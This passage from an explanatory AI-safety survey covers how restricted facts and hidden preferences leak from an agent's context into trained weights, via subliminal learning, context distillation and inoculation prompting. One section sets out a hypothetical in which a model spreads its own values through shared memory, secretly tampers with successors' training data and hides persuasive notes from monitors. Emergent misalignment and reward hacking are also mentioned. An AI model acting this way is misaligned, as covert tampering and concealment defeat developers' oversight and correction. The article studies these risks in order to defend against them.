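where p is the probability the model already gives that token. With the protocol still in the context, the model can copy the temperature, so p might be 0.95 and the push 0.05. But the provider might delete the passage from the transcript first, to save space or because it is restricted. The model then has to produce the temperature from the question alone. If p is 0.02, the push is 0.98, about 20 times as large. Deleting the restricted document makes the leak worse.

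Reinforcement learning also scales the update by how much better than usual the answer scored, so her good rating makes the model more likely to produce the words that contain the secret.

### Context distillation

Some researchers move text from the context into the weights on purpose. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation to save the space and computation that a long prompt takes up. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the prompt. Training pulls a second copy, the student, towards the teacher's predictions without showing it the prompt:

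loss = KL(teacher's predictions with the context ‖ student's predictions without it)

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used context distillation to move instructions, worked reasoning and examples into the weights. In a newer version, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student model generates an answer without the context, and training moves its predictions towards those of a teacher model that has the context. A provider that deletes the protocol and trains on the answer accidentally performs a crude form of context distillation.

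A model can learn more from a document when it also trains on its own restatements of the content. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on short passages, one at a time, then asked questions about each without showing it. The model answered 32.7% correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding a list of implications the model had drawn from the passage raised accuracy to 39.7%, and using reinforcement learning to make these lists more instructive raised it to 47.0%. When the model trained on 200 passages together, accuracy was 32.2% with the passages alone and 43.8% with the improved lists.

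Masking the retrieved text would have covered the version this model learned least from. But these lists were written to teach, while an agent's answer may mention a temperature only once. The risk is greater for a popular protocol that appears in thousands of transcripts, worded differently each time.

### Search agents trained with masks

Masking became common in search agents because it makes training more stable. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a query, reads three retrieved passages, and repeats this until it answers, earning a reward only if the answer is right. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the seven-billion-weight model scored 43.1% with retrieved text masked and 34.3% without masking, and a three-billion-weight model scored 30.3% and 26.2%. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller difference with another model, which scored 36.1% with masking and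 34.5% without. Neither comparison measured whether the masked facts stayed out of the weights.

One of Jin and colleagues' examples shows how retrieved facts could get into the weights. The question is where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The model reads that the perfume is Britney Spears's and puts her name in its next query. It then reads that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, and repeats this in its reasoning, in another query and in its answer. If this transcript were used in training, the loss would cover all the model's repetitions of these facts but not the retrieved passages.

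In *R1-Searcher++*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wanted their agent to remember what it found. They masked the retrieved documents, but had a second model turn successful searches into reasoning that reached the same answer without searching. They then trained the agent on this reasoning with the documents removed. The agent searched 42.9% less often than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of that reduction probably comes from a separate reward for searching less, so the figure doesn't measure how many facts the agent memorised.

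Facts supplied in context are hard to trace in real agents because the agents already know so much. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) could answer 26% of one set of questions in at least one of four attempts without searching. They might have learned the answers in pretraining or in later training on searches.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

A provider could search its transcripts for 31 °C and remove every mention, but a preference is harder to find because it can pass from one model to another through unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and used software to discard every reply that contained anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats, became more likely to name cats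 as its favourite animal.

The teacher's love of cats was only in its context. Similarly, an agent whose opinions shifted after reading a long political text might pass the shift on to a model trained on its code, even though a search of that code for political words would find nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

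The effect often fails to appear. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model, using its usual system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. Without the system prompt at test time, the rate was only 12.9%. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and no preference transferred when they trained all the weights instead of a small adapter. They concluded that the effect was a fragile product of adapters.

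*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a replication by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) of the research group EleutherAI, contradicts part of that conclusion. They found transfer when they trained all the weights, and also between models with different origins. They used models that had only been pretrained, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did. The last column gives the median percentage-point rise in the animal's probability among those students.

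| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far the strongest within one model, which is the usual situation when a provider trains a model on its own transcripts.

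Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with copies saved during pretraining. Early copies were poor at both passing on and acquiring the preference, even when the teacher's own preference for the animal was near-perfect. Transfer through numbers rose sharply late in pretraining, at a different point for each model. In a second design, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A copy saved after 2,000 steps could already pass on a preference in this design but could hardly acquire one. The ability to acquire one appeared by 4,000 steps.

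Most of the detailed results come from models with 160 million weights and concern favourite animals, trees or colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the models' language. None of these experiments tested whether a fact such as the temperature in a protocol can be transferred this way.

Knowledge supplied in context may also reach the weights through grading. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model scored a student's answers, and the judge's preference reached the student through the scores in 17 of 48 settings. A provider that uses one model to grade another's transcripts would also have to consider what was in the grader's context.

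### Values that spread through memory

The cat experiment passes a trait on once, while *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what might happen if a trait spread through a whole deployment. Its hypothetical example is a model that only occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. In one session, the model leaves a note in shared memory urging later instances to do more for AI welfare. Some of them read the note and add their own. A rare concern could in time become a lasting goal, strong enough to make the model secretly tamper with its successors' training data.

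The memory could be a searchable store of notes or a shared codebase. It could also be the weights, if the developer trains the model every few days on recent conversations and code so that it can recall them without looking them up. Redwood argues that bad values might spread more than others through selection, because a model with the goal of long-term influence has a reason to shape later sessions, while one whose only goal is to finish its task does not.

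An audit before release could miss this, because the model may behave well until thousands of sessions have altered the memory. Redwood suggests several countermeasures:

- Ask the original model, which is still mostly trustworthy, to look for suspicious notes and to help build test memories containing bad ones.
- Repeat the alignment audits during deployment.
- Keep separate memories, delete them periodically, or return to earlier weights.
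- Have a copy of the model without access to the memory monitor the others.
- Store memories as readable text.

A model persuaded by a note may not report it, and a monitor without the memory may lack the context to interpret the model's behavior. Redwood expects that combining the model's help with repeated audits and a memoryless monitor could remove much of the risk with little downside.

Redwood calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. The nearest experimental evidence is mildly reassuring. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before, and traits that reached the first student slowly faded. But Redwood's argument depends on a model trying to pass something on, which those models weren't doing.

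### When context protects the weights

Text in the context can also keep a bad trait out of the weights. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes it when the model is deployed. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

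The same method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code become broadly malicious. The models became much less malicious when the training examples began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant," though they still wrote insecure code. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the flaws did not reduce the malicious behavior.

The push formula helps explain this. An instruction to be evil makes an evil answer more probable, so 1 − p is small and training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. The protocol likewise makes the temperature more probable while it stays in the context. A provider that trains on an agent's reaction to a corrupting document may therefore do less harm by leaving the document in the context, although Tan and colleagues tested short instructions, not retrieved text.

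The model also has to understand the instruction. In one experiment, a prompt that relied on an invented association protected the model only after the researchers had taught it that association. A model trained on text with no discussion of misbehaving AI might be harder to inoculate.

The protection is incomplete. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts resembling those used in training brought the misbehaviour back, often even when their meaning was the opposite. A model trained with a corrupting document in its context might similarly misbehave whenever it retrieved a similar one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that giving some training examples neutral prompts instead reduced this leakage on average. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the technique only partly prevents reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but Anthropic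 has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### Keeping track of derived text

To keep the protocol out of the next model, a provider would have to label text throughout the system. The software that retrieves a restricted passage can label it with its source, and the training program can use that label to mask the passage. Anything the model writes afterwards also needs the label, because it may repeat the content. This includes later search queries (as the Spears example shows), notes saved to memory, and the output of any other session that reads those notes.

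The provider would then exclude all the labelled text from training, including any synthetic data based on it. It would lose the transcripts in which the agent does its most specialised work. The provider could still train on what the agent wrote before the first restricted passage arrived, which might teach the agent when to search but not how to use what it finds. Or it could use the rest to train a removable module for approved users.

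Labels don't catch preferences the model has absorbed from unlabelled text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and blocks subliminal transfer without harming performance on the intended task, but the tests used deliberately prepared data.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Masking retrieved text | Makes search agents more accurate; not tested for secrecy |
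| Excluding derived text | Not tested |
| Leaving the source in context during training | Indirect, from inoculation with short prompts |
| Blocking hidden preferences | Tested on prepared datasets |
| Memoryless monitors and memory resets | Proposed, not tested against spreading values |

A provider could test the labels with invented facts, much as TOFU uses invented authors. It would put the facts in the restricted store, let agents work with them, and train a model on the labelled transcripts. It would then ask the model about the facts with retrieval off, before and after the kind of retraining that Deeb and Roger used to expose hidden knowledge. Reliably correct answers would mean the labels did not cover all the restricted material.
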